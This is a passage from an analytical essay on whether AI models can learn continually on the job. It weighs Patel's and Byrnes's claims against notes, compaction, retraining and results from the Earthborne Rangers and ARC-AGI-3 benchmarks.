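A model can carry a lesson further by writing what it has found out in a file, which the scaffold saves and puts into later prompts. Compaction does something similar within a long task by replacing the conversation with a summary when the context is nearly full. Either way, the model keeps only what was written down. Patel describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. A model also has to judge when a note is relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi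 K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it.

Developers can also change the weights by training the model on its own experience. A commenter on *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* thought this could take fairly few resources, but warned that new training interferes with what a model has already learned. Training can also produce a model that can recite a fact but not use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training models on a series of invented facts. Models trained on a bare statement of each fact scored 27.4 percentage points higher at reciting the facts than at using them, and training on varied restatements cut the gap to 5.4 points. The study leaves open whether a model can keep accumulating facts this way.

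*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a way to move what a model learns from its context into its weights. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. The student attempts the task, and training pushes its predictions towards the teacher's. The aim is for the model to no longer need the demonstration.

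### Can notes do the work of new weights?

Models that keep notes already have some lasting memory, so their memory differs from people's only in degree. The difference Patel describes is one of kind only if practised skill includes something that can't be written down in notes. Playing the saxophone plainly does, because a player has to train lips and fingers, but it is less clear that editing transcripts does.

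The amount of text in an office job isn't an obvious barrier. Suppose an employee reads and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, enough for seven weeks of such work. Six months would need about 3.5 million, which is less than two doublings of that limit. It is harder to say whether a model can make sense of that much unfamiliar material.

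Steven Byrnes thinks a language model can't master an unfamiliar subject from material in its prompt. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he describes a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text without linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, or anything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, however much it wrote.

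Byrnes's reason is that nearly every sentence in such a textbook relates one unfamiliar concept to another. A student who studies it for weeks comes to understand it because her brain changes. A model's weights don't change, so on every run it has to make sense of the textbook within the same fixed number of layers. Any notes it writes are more text of the same sort. Byrnes argues that the student's notes wouldn't help her much either if she could send them back in time to herself before she had studied the subject.

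A commenter replied that the internal attention states a model keeps from earlier text can do the same job as updated weights. The model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to itself, which its lower layers could then build on. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as text, and eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrix multiplication.

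Whether this matters may depend on how many new concepts build on one another. To use invented numbers, if a network had 100 layers and needed ten to build each concept on the one before, it could handle a chain of ten. That might be enough to learn an employer's habits but not a new branch of mathematics. The commenter conceded that current models would fail Byrnes's test, but doubted that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as linear algebra, since AI research already has well-developed concepts.

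Byrnes's argument also applies only to models whose weights are fixed. He allows that a system that repeatedly collected data and retrained its model might learn continually. But he doubts that language models working alone could come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights.

Replying to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that retraining could resemble the way people learn on the job, which is to notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he called these gaps "more like quantitative than qualitative" and said both were narrowing. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. If so, the tasks that matter most to Aschenbrenner's forecast don't need human-level continual learning.

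Kokotajlo gave even odds that models would have the ability by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expects AI to speed up the research that produces it. In *AI 2027*, developers retrain their model on data from real jobs every week and later every day. Companies already release new models every few months, so the change on this path is in how often they update them.

Others have been even more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nobody can check that prediction without knowing what would count as satisfying. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast post, Patel expected companies to release partial versions soon but thought human-level continual learning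 might take another five to ten years.

### Level and rate of improvement

Suppose a model completes six objectives in a game whether it plays two rounds or ten, and its successor completes eleven either way. The successor's score is nearly double, but neither model has learned from playing. A third model that completes six objectives after two rounds and eleven after ten has learned a lot, but its final score is the same as the successor's. A benchmark that reports only final scores can't distinguish the third model from the successor. To detect learning, researchers have to measure how quickly a model improves with practice.

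Most evidence of progress in games concerns how well models play. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported in October 2026 that leading models won over 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a card game, on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. Months earlier, the leading models could barely beat the game. This compares newer models with older ones, so it doesn't show that any one model gets better with practice.

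Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test that separates the two. In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives, of which Epoch counted up to 21. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know good strategies from training. It consists almost entirely of text cards, so poor vision is unlikely to explain poor play. The part Epoch used takes a person two to four hours.

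Each model played this part 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook available and encouragement to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the model could experiment in the earlier ones. An experienced player had scored 20. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed far below that and showed no visible improvement, even over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch's final scores alone would have looked like modest progress at learning the game.

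The models' play suggests why they didn't improve. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5, which allows only five, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which allows fewer than eight. The models also hardly experimented. The game offers 32 basic types of deck, but in their practice playthroughs, models used their favourite type at least half the time, and in some cases every time. A player who keeps trying the same thing has little to learn from, so the flat scores may be due to poor exploration as much as to an inability to retain lessons.

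Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that they had trouble following a good strategy as well as finding one. The guide was partly responsible, though, since a later version with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. Epoch also informally tried letting models run code and using more elaborate scaffolds, without significant gains, but warned that it might have missed a simple way to get better results.

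### Results since July

Epoch changed its method later that month. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that a model's score is now the better of its last two playthroughs. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts from this the score the same model gets in a separate run of only two playthroughs, both of which count. This is stricter than comparing early and late games in one run, because a model with time to experiment might not try to score well at first.

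The software's handling of memory affected scores. GPT-5.5 scored nearly three objectives more when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when the context was allowed to fill up, while Claude Fable 5 did worse with the lower limit. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch in July, thought the game was very well constructed but that the memory arrangements held the models back. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make the agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure.

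At the time of the audit, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Within a few months of Epoch publishing its report, it was no longer true that models learn nothing from practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one of Epoch's settings, and other leading models had gained two or three.

These gains are uncertain. Suppose a model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of three objectives, and Epoch makes five runs of each length. The standard error of the difference is then

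3 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 objectives

A gain of two or three could easily be chance, but a gain of five is probably too large for that. Picking the largest gain from several settings does exaggerate the improvement, though. Epoch stopped its 18-playthrough runs in September because the extra games had made little difference, so it is unclear whether the newer models would keep improving after ten.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how level and rate can still be confused. Ou and Avery Yen reported that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best of the people Epoch tested had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it bypassed much of the game. A model could find such a trick by reading the card list before its first game or by experimenting over several games, but only experimenting would count as learning from experience. A high level can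 also hide learning, since a model that starts at 19 objectives can gain at most two more.

Between July and August, Epoch had 13 people complete the experiment and offered a bonus for reaching ten objectives, a score it labelled "better than AI". After Astra's release, Epoch reported that leading models performed better on average than the median person. This result compares levels of performance, so it doesn't show that the models learn as fast as people do.

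### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter period. It gives the player no examples, unlike ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the player has to learn each game by playing it. People in ARC Prize's trials attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. Because the games are new and the score depends on how few actions a player needs, a high score reflects learning during the game. Training on similar games could still reduce how much a model has to learn.

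Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, compared with under 1% for March's best score and 99.9% for Astra with OpenAI's context management. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains much of the gap between Astra's two scores through tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

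OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. With OpenAI's context management, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation.

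Astra's weights didn't change during a game on either harness, so it could learn these games without new weights, but it did so reliably only when the software preserved enough of its earlier work. It makes more sense to attribute this ability to the model and its memory system together than to either alone. The standard score still shows how well Astra manages when it has to decide for itself what to write down. The gap between the two scores suggests that its notes left out a lot that mattered, which was Patel's complaint about summaries.

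Both benchmarks are much shorter than the six months Patel had in mind. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about ten minutes, and ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers take 20 to 40 hours. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours and involves changing goals and colleagues whose reactions are hard to interpret. Astra's near-perfect score and Opus 5.5's gains show that models can learn over the shorter periods without changes to their weights, but they don't show that notes will remain useful after growing for months.

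### Scoring the difference

Patel and Byrnes make different claims, which do differently on the six criteria:

| Criterion | Patel: models don't improve on the job as people do | Byrnes: understanding new concepts requires new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind definition | Mostly passes, since researchers can measure how much people improve with practice | Clear for the linear algebra test, doubtful for most jobs |
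| Backtest | Passes, though the stricter claim that models don't improve at all fails on the newest board-game results | Unclear, since people disagree about which results needed new concepts |
| Cause | Fixed weights are a real cause, but notes and retraining offer ways round it | Plausible, but nobody has tested whether text passes on too little |
| Flat progress | Yes in July 2026, no by October | Nobody has measured it |
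| Rival explanations | Only partly excluded, since memory settings and poor exploration affect the scores | Not excluded |
| Dated prediction | Even odds by 2032, which neither outcome would refute | No date, but one success would refute it |

A stronger test of Patel's claim would use a job that models haven't trained for and that people keep getting better at for months. Two copies of the same AI system would do the job for six months alongside several new employees. One copy would keep its notes and any changes to its weights, while the other would return to its starting state every week. Judges would compare work from each month without knowing who had done it. If the first copy finished well ahead of the second, was still improving in the last month, and had gained as much as the typical employee, the difference Patel claims would no longer hold for that job. Apart from training on the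 system's own work, developers would have to leave the underlying model unchanged during the test, or gains from a better replacement could be mistaken for learning.

Byrnes's claim would be refuted if a model trained without linear algebra learned it from textbooks in its prompt and then made progress beyond them. The experiment would be difficult because somebody would have to remove every trace of linear algebra from the training data, including much of physics, statistics and computing, and then train a model from scratch. Even a small model's success would be enough to refute the claim, but its failure would be weak evidence, since a larger model might succeed.
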